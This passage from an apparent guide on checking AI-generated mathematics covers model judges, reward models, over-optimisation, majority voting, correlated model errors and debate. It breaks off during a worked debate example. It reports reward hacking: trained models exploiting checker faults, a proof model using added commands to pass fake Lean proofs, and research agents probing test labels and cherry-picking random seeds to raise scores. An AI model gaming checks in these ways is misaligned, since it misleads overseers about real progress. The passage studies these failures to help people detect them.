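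Human graders often disagree about how much a flaw matters. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts give each of 48 olympiad solutions a mark out of seven. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

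Strict judges also reject good work. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it had treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or unusual notation, as a real error. Sun's step-by-step judge caught all ten flawed proofs but failed to confirm three valid ones. In one case, it did not accept that a certain group was linear, which specialists in that area take for granted.

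AI reviewers' objections are especially likely to be false when they concern mathematics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers papers without planted errors and asked a panel to assess their complaints. The panel found that 30% of the mathematical complaints about astrophysics papers and 67% of those about machine-learning papers were clearly false, compared with 3% of general complaints. A researcher who receives a list of supposed mathematical errors should check each one before changing anything.

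### What to do with a pass

Two language-model judges can overrate the same bad proof. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an AI system that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system's own verifier and a separate jury of models both gave substantial credit to its proofs for Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each proof one point out of seven.

The risk is greater on an open problem, where no official grader will correct the mistake. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), a group of AI agents worked on an unsolved problem, and the system would announce a solution only if all its verifiers approved. If it had relied on one of those verifiers alone, it would have announced a solution three times. Luck helped prevent this, because another verifier sometimes failed to return a usable verdict, and the system counted that as a rejection. No expert examined the three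 proofs, and the problem is still open.

A pass means the judge looked for a fault and did not find one. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) makes this point about its own AI verifier and adds that a false lemma would go undetected if both the model that proposed it and the model that checked it accepted it. A pass therefore doesn't justify announcing a result or building on it.

A language model judge does help a mathematician decide what to read first. Suppose 1,000 candidate answers include 20 correct ones, and the judge has the same error rates as the models in the Ramanujan test. It would accept about 14 of the correct answers and 114 of the others. She could then read those 128 answers instead of all 1,000, but she would still have to check them before publishing, because about nine in ten would be wrong.

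## Reward models and the effect of optimising against a check

Researchers can train a model specifically to score answers, instead of prompting a general-purpose model to judge them. They call it a *reward model* because they mostly use its scores as rewards in *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that makes a language model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. A mathematician can also use a reward model as a validator, for example by scoring fifty candidate answers and reading the highest-scoring one first. Both uses favour whatever scores highest, which may be an excellent answer or a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly.

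### Learning a score from comparisons

The usual training data consists of pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which one a person or another model preferred. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for creative writing, describes a common way to build such a model, in which developers take a language model, add a layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and retrain the whole model on the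 pairs.

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so the scores have no natural pass mark. The training data doesn't supply one either. If both answers in a pair are wrong, the person still has to choose one, and the model learns to score that answer higher.

An *outcome* reward model gives the whole answer one score. A *process* reward model scores each step, which can show where a proof goes wrong. But it needs labels for individual steps, and these are hard to get right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checks, reports that about 20% of the labels in one well-known set are wrong. A *generative* reward model writes text as part of its assessment. The one in *IRPM* (2026) writes a critique and then a score, so the same answer can receive different scores on different runs. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*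 (2025) notes that generative models make better use of extra computing time.

### From solved problems to unsolved ones

A reward model learns from questions where someone could tell better answers from worse ones. An open problem may need an unfamiliar kind of answer, and even among solved problems, a score that works well on one set can work badly on another. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined Weaver, a score that combines several weaker validators. Picking the highest-scoring of 4 to 64 candidates gave a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time on competition mathematics, but only about 43% of the time on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A single call to a model judge did better on GPQA.

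Scores can also reflect the difficulty of the question. On a set of software bugs, the AUC was 79% when Iyengar pooled answers to different tasks, but 75% for answers to the same task. Someone choosing between answers to one open problem needs the same-task comparison.

Harder problems and stronger generators both make validation less reliable. Gupta and Joshi describe a validator used without reference answers. It rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. The validator's false-pass rate rose from 32% to 83% as the generator became stronger.

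Changing the pass mark can sometimes help. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a larger and a smaller version of the same model, and 16 of 19 reward models passed the larger version's more often. The difference disappeared after he set a separate pass mark for each version, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Nobody can set the mark this way on an open problem, because it requires answers already known to be correct.

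### What selection does to an imperfect check

Suppose a problem is too hard for the generator, so every attempt is wrong, and a validator passes each wrong attempt with probability 5%. The chance that it rejects all 60 of 60 independent attempts is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The chance of at least one false pass is therefore about 95%, and the expected number is three. To reduce the chance of any false pass to 5%, the validator could pass only about one wrong attempt in 1,170.

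Real attempts are rarely independent. Attempts that share a mistake tend to pass or fail together, so the chance of at least one false pass is lower than the calculation suggests. But if the validator misses the shared mistake, many attempts may pass, and the number of passes can be mistaken for confirmation.

If some attempts are correct, making more of them helps up to a point. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that makes N independent attempts and submits one of those that pass, chosen at random. With base rate p, recall r and false-pass rate f, an attempt passes with probability s = pr + (1 − p)f, and

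chance of submitting a correct answer = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one answer passes. It approaches 100% as N grows, but precision stays the same. The validator in the earlier example, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, has a precision of about 8% at a base rate of 1%. With this validator, the chance of submitting a correct answer is 0.9% with one attempt and 5.7% with ten, and it can never exceed the precision.

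Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave an early demonstration of this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write short programs, used ordinary test suites as the validator, then ran much larger suites to see which of the passing programs were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

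Programs that passed the check were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, a passing program was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so even unlimited attempts would not have let them match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each false pass. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. The models solved the easy tasks quickly, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. These experiments covered only programming, and for some models the false passes increased much more gradually, which the researchers could not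 explain.

Iyengar later measured the share of wrong programs that passed the tests, rather than the share of passing programs that were wrong. It rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but those it does write are harder for the tests to catch. The stronger model might therefore produce more false passes on a problem that neither model can solve.

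The number of attempts also affects how strict a validator should be. Iyengar found that applying a model judge to a single attempt at fixing a software bug lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there was no other attempt to use. His planning method used no judge for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two and a stricter one for four or more. In every setting he tested, a version of the method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available plan, but it first needed a sample of tasks with known answers.

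Many systems submit the candidate with the highest score instead of choosing among those that pass. As the number of attempts grows, the result comes to depend on what share of the very highest-scoring answers are correct. If the highest scores mostly go to answers that exploit a fault in the validator, more attempts make the result worse.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed to know the true quality of a very large number of answers, and asking people would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller *proxy* reward models on those choices. They then optimised answers against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how their quality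 changed.

They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

Their formulas use d, the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For the best of n answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, is approximately

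best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants fitted to the data, with different values for each method. Roughly, α measures the early gain and β measures how quickly it wears off. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. That range covers a sixtyfold increase in the number of answers, but d increases only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

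Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. The gold score comes from another model, so the curves do not show how much quality would have fallen as judged by people.

Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

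Random noise alone would not necessarily make true quality decline as the proxy score rises. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, which are both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score four points above average would then have a mean true quality two points above average. The improvement is half what the score suggests, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that a fall in quality must have another cause, such as errors that are more common among the highest-scoring answers.

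### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Training can tolerate many random errors in the rewards. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the errors. Other models are less robust, and one collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

An error that a model can learn to trigger does much more damage. In another experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. In a third, the judge wrongly rewarded certain opening phrases, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Training can reinforce such a phrase only if the model sometimes produces it, so a check may seem reliable until the model happens to do so.

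Checking only part of an answer creates a similar problem. In a small experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, but the checker tested only the last pair. An answer with only the last pair right earned the same reward as a fully correct one, so the reward did not favour getting the other five pairs right.

A model trained to write formal proofs can also learn to cheat the proof checker. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that a model allowed to add its own commands and helper definitions to Lean proofs learned to use them to get fake proofs accepted. The developers wrote a stricter program to inspect the structure of each proof and resumed training from an earlier point, which largely stopped the cheating.

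### Rubrics

When a program can't check the answers to a question, developers can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats an answer key as a special case of a rubric, with matching the key as the only criterion.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues used rubrics to train a model to write research plans. Another model extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each of thousands of published papers. A frozen copy of the original model then graded the plans against these criteria, which the model writing the plans could not see. Early in the work the plans grew much longer, so the researchers imposed a length limit.

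In a 225-hour study, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the criteria. Their preferences are better evidence of improvement than the training score, because the experts had no part in the training. However, they judged the plans without carrying them out. The criteria came from completed research, whereas someone with an open problem would have to write a rubric without knowing what the solution requires.

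The quality of the judge strongly affects how much undeserved credit a model learns to obtain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then had a panel of three frontier models regrade the answers. With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers also examined the criteria the model had newly received credit for. In medicine, the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

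Even the strong judge could not make up for an incomplete rubric. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it used the medical rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78% when it judged the answers as a whole. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less accurate and less relevant. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong, and about 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, with only about 9% for avoiding errors and other unwanted content.

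### A verifier trained to find faults in proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a generative reward model to check proofs without a reference solution. Experts marked model-written proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The reward model learned to describe any faults in a proof and predict the experts' mark, receiving more reward the closer its prediction was.

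The verifier could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right mark while inventing the fault. The researchers therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the mark. After they added its feedback to the reward, the meta-verifier's average score for the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier predicted the marks as accurately as before.

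The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that wrote proofs and assessed its own work. The reward was higher when the model identified a mistake in its proof than when it claimed that a faulty proof was correct. As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder training examples. In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled these without human help. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of them, the system labelled the proof correct. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but a faulty proof would have entered the training data labelled as correct if the verifier had missed its faults.

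For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping if one passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proofs.

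These are impressive results for a verifier without reference solutions, but the competition problems all had solutions within reach of a good student. On an open problem, 64 checks by one model will not catch an error that the model cannot recognise. The search can also produce about 8,000 revised proofs over its 16 rounds. If all of them were wrong and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing all 64 checks, at least one would almost certainly pass.

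### Research steered by a score

AI agents can also optimise a whole research project. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The researchers scored each method from 0, for no improvement over the weak model, to 1, for matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of them spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

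The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Others changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on new kinds of data. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only on mathematics. A leading method gave no clear improvement when they applied it to a much larger model with Anthropic's production system. The agents had made real progress, but a score of 0.97 on one dataset greatly overstated how well their methods generalised.

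*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a follow-up study with stronger protections. Agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if any one of them did not improve. The researchers rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities and kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents.

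On the benchmarks the agents were optimising, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which monitoring found cheating. For deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they could make more than 150 attempts in a run and learn from the scores, while the six researchers could not revise their proposals.

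### Signs of over-optimisation and what helps

The clearest sign of over-optimisation against a check is a growing gap between the score that guides the search and a second score that is not used in the search. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the same answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A judge that is too generous by a constant amount raises all its scores equally, so it does not make the gap grow.

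The training score alone may not be enough to detect the problem. In the runs with a weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the training score was still at or near its highest at the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked. They also tested a signal that needs no second judge, which compares how likely the model is to write certain answers when it is given the rubric and when it isn't. In every run, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

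Over-optimising against a reward model sometimes shows in the answers, which become longer, repetitive or even empty. Rewording the answers can also expose it. In one case Gupta and Joshi cite, a model was trained against a process reward model, and 43% of its improvement in score vanished when the researchers rephrased its answers.

Gupta and Joshi also collect evidence on remedies.

| Remedy | What improved | What remained |
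|---|---|---|
| Training a judge on phrases that fool it | Average false passes during training fell from 655 to 42 | New phrases still fooled it 9% to 31% of the time |
| Using a trusted check during training | Every second step prevented collapse | The model kept producing the exploit |
| Repairing the 18 worst sets of program tests | About half of the expected false passes disappeared | The other half |
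| Securing the graders of AI agents | Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no loss of task success | Most such tests took place outside training |

Only seven of the surveyed studies tested defences against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. Stopping training early is simpler, but it requires knowing when to stop. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that point.

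A reviewer should ask how many attempts came before a finished answer, and whether the generator was trained against the check or had access to its results while revising. A second check that played no part in the search stays independent only while its results are hidden from the generator. If the answer fails and she returns it for revision with the result, the check becomes part of the search, and a later pass is weaker evidence. Even a few such results can be too many. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed their agents' tricks only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

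## Agreement between independent attempts

Once a model has attempted a question many times, a reviewer can compare the answers with one another as well as score each one. If forty of fifty attempts end with the same number, that number is more likely to be right than one that came up once. For much the same reason, scientists trust a measurement more when a second laboratory reproduces it. But as with Weyuker's two programs, the attempts may agree because they share a mistake.

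### Counting final answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called *self-consistency* in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The user samples many attempts at a question, with enough randomness that the model tries different lines of reasoning. A program then picks the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. With 40 attempts per question, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

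The method relies on wrong arguments reaching many different answers while correct ones reach the same answer. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that attempt. Accuracy was 74.1%, no better than with a plain count, because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong attempts.

Self-consistency requires short answers that a program can compare. The answer to one of the research problems that Son and colleagues collected turns out to be the number of certain subsets of an algebraic structure. Correct solutions give 11,504, while a plausible solution that counts the wrong objects gives 170. A program can easily count the votes for each number. But fifty attempted proofs of a theorem all end with that theorem, so their matching conclusions don't show which proofs are valid. Son and colleagues left voting out of their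 comparison of validators because the validity of a research solution often can't be reduced to a single label.

A reviewer can partly measure agreement by comparing something inside the proofs, such as the value of a constant or the main lemma, or by checking only whether each attempt concludes that the conjecture is true. For open-ended text, a 2023 method called universal self-consistency shows a model all the responses and asks it which one agrees best with the rest, but this reintroduces the biases of a model judge.

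A vote on whether a conjecture is true is also weaker evidence than a vote on a number, because all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 attempts at science questions with four options and competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.20 to 0.38 on the science questions and 0.31 to 0.59 on the competition problems. Even the strongest correlation was too weak for agreement alone to justify accepting an answer.

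### Condorcet's arithmetic

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of n independent attempts is right with probability p. For odd n, the chance that the majority is right is

the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts are right.

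| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

The rows for 60% and 40% mirror each other. About six attempts in ten agree in both, so the size of the majority doesn't show whether it is right.

When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) proves that, as the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model is most likely to give. If the correct answer appears in 20% of attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 5%, the correct answer will almost certainly win given enough attempts. It will almost certainly lose if one wrong answer appears in 25%.

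A model is unlikely to answer an open problem correctly in most of its attempts. People have already tried the obvious approaches, and if a model usually gave the right answer and experts could confirm it, the problem wouldn't stay open for long. The right answer can still be the most common one if the wrong answers are scattered, but it may not be if one wrong answer is especially tempting. If a hundred attempts had each tested Pólya's conjecture on only the first million numbers, all of them would have wrongly concluded that it was true.

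Tempting wrong answers are common on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for the first and from 27% to 31% for the second, because voting helped on fewer problems but by a larger amount. Someone with a single open problem can't rely on that average gain, because they can't tell whether voting helps or hurts on their problem.

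### What shared mistakes cost

Condorcet's formula assumes independent errors. Let c be the correlation between the errors of two attempts, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If one vote has variance σ², the average of n equally correlated votes has variance

(σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)c)

The average of m independent votes would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*:

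m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

At c = 0.3, 64 attempts count as 64/19.9, or about 3.2 independent ones. The first eight count as 2.6, so the other 56 add only about 0.6. Even with unlimited attempts, the effective size can't exceed 1/c, which is about 3.3 here.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) explain in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that attempts from a single model are independent on any given question. They look correlated across a set of questions because some questions are harder than others.

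Suppose a model answers two-option questions and is right 90% of the time on half of them and 30% on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority of 11 attempts is almost always right on the easier half but right only 8% of the time on the harder half. That averages 54%, which is worse than a single attempt and well below the 75% that the table above suggests for a model with a 60% average. More attempts establish more precisely which answer the model tends to give, but they don't show whether the question is hard.

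Fortuna and Bertalanič ran up to 30 attempts with each of 13 small models. On grade-school mathematics, the chance that at least one attempt was right rose from 34% to 54%, but voting achieved almost none of this gain. The models had to answer before explaining their reasoning, which probably explains much of the difference from Wang's results. On rough numerical estimates, averaging reduced the error by only about 6%, because most of the error came from biases repeated in every attempt.

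Asking the same model to work in different ways may not help much either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a system for competition mathematics that prompted the model to start with small cases in some attempts and to work backwards in others. No change to the prompts moved the score by more than about two points, whereas switching to a stronger model raised it by eight.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

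The obvious remedy is to poll models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how independent models are, using multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random wrong choices. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

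Models shared more errors when they came from the same company. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. The researchers therefore calculated

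(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Observed agreement accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option. Among 130 models, it rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions, which often include a tempting wrong option. This may exaggerate how often models would make the same mistake when writing their own answers. But shared failures also appear on open-ended mathematics. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. No vote among these models could have answered those 17 correctly, though a few may reflect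 errors in the answer key.

A vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different models, so 30 estimates carried only as much information as about 1.65 independent ones. Panels of model judges have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine carried only as much information as about two independent judges.

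Strong agreement within one model can be just as misleading. In Ding's data, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts gave the same answer on 77% of the science questions, but that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller version of the model gave less consistent answers and was slightly more accurate. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones would get more of these questions right, but the example shows that one model can be more consistent than another without being more accurate.

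*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It used a panel of other models to choose among answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2. Compared with taking DeepSeek's own most common answer, this raised accuracy by 20 points on one competition, 8 on a set of olympiad problems and 3 on difficult science questions. The 20-point gain is less impressive than it looks because that competition has only 30 problems, and the two methods tied on the following year's competition.

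How much a second model helps depends on its accuracy as well as its independence. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation c, they both accept a share

p² + c·p(1 − p)

If two attempts each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1% when their errors are independent and 3.7% when their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers the 3.7% to 2.8%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.3 lowers it more, to 1.7%.

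In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers to read from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different kind of classifier, that share rose slightly. A reviewer choosing a second model should therefore look first for one that is good at the subject, and then for one from another company.

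### Training on the majority answer

Researchers have also used agreement as a reward in training. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 answers to each question, treated the most common one as correct and rewarded attempts that matched it. The model trained on the test questions without seeing any reference answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on a 2024 competition. On other tests, the trained model's average attempt was more accurate than the original model's majority vote.

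This worked even though the majority answer was right on only 37% of the competition problems at the start, because, as Zuo and colleagues explain, most rewards were still correct. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten attempts give 5, 5, 5, 7 and six different wrong numbers. The majority answer is 5, so the three 5s wrongly earn a reward and the 7 wrongly earns nothing. The other six attempts correctly earn nothing, so six of the ten rewards are correct. In the experiment, 92% of the early rewards were correct.

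That figure makes the method look better than it is, since a rule that never gave a reward would have been right about 87% of the time. Whenever the majority is wrong, every rewarded attempt is wrong too. The model presumably learned most from problems where the majority was right, and some of what it learned carried over to others. The gains also shrank as problems got harder. A smaller Qwen model gained 45 points on the easiest fifth of a test's difficulty scale and 17 on the hardest. Mistral-Nemo's score on the 2024 competition fell from 0.8% to zero.

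With longer training, agreement can stop indicating correctness. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same method and at first matched the results of training on true answers. On a large set of difficult problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had started to write near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes a reward that depends only on agreement, because identical answers always match the majority.

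The researchers found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy fell on a small set of problems with known answers.
- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without an answer key by how strongly the attempts agreed.

None of these corrects a majority that was wrong from the start. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate errors caused by taking too few samples from errors caused by the model favouring a wrong answer. Their method makes training more cautious where another sample might change the vote, and it matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 tests. They conclude that the second kind of error generally can't be identified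 without outside information. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most later versions of test-time reinforcement learning still depend on how often an answer appears.

A reviewer should ask whether a model was trained to agree with itself. If it was, fifty matching answers may show only that the training worked. Such training can also make a model give the same answer to every question, which the reviewer can quickly check by asking it several unrelated ones.

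### Looking for contradictions

A reviewer can also check whether a model's answers to different questions are consistent. If a model answers yes when asked whether 61 is less than 72, and yes when asked separately whether 61 is greater than 72, the reviewer can tell, without knowing any arithmetic, that at least one answer is wrong. The same applies if a model answers that a theorem is true for all graphs but false for a particular kind of graph.

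Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite claims to measure errors that two models share. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one. The fraction of pairs where this happens gives a minimum for the share of false claims that both models accept, and calculating it doesn't require an answer key. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the check shows that they share at least six errors.

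In the other four, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The researchers call this a *flip*. A flip is consistent, so it looks the same as a correct pair of answers. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the test.

For an open conjecture, a reviewer can ask for a proof in one session and a disproof in another. If the model returns a convincing argument for each, at least one is wrong. This shows that the model can argue convincingly for a false statement on this subject, which is a good reason to distrust both arguments until someone has checked them. If the model argues for the same side in both sessions, that side may be right, or the model may have switched to the wrong side in one of them.

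The check also becomes less useful as models become more consistent. A model trained to give opposite answers to opposite claims would rarely contradict itself, and nearly all its remaining errors would be flips.

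## Debate and adversarial criticism

A reviewer can let the two sides attack each other's arguments instead of asking for a proof and a disproof in separate sessions. In *debate*, two models dispute a claim in front of a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model. The judge doesn't have to settle the whole question alone, because each side gains by pointing out exactly where the other goes wrong. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly.

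### How a debate narrows

In a debate, two models see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and whatever one model gains the other loses. A complete case for an answer may branch into hundreds of smaller arguments, but a debate follows only one branch. One model challenges the weakest point in the other's case, the other defends it, and the first then challenges the weakest point of the defence.

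Suppose a model claims to have proved that infinitely many primes are one less than a power of 2. Its proof has three steps:

1. There are infinitely many primes p.
2. Whenever p is prime, 2ᵖ − 1 is also prime.
3. Different values of p give different values of 2ᵖ − 1.

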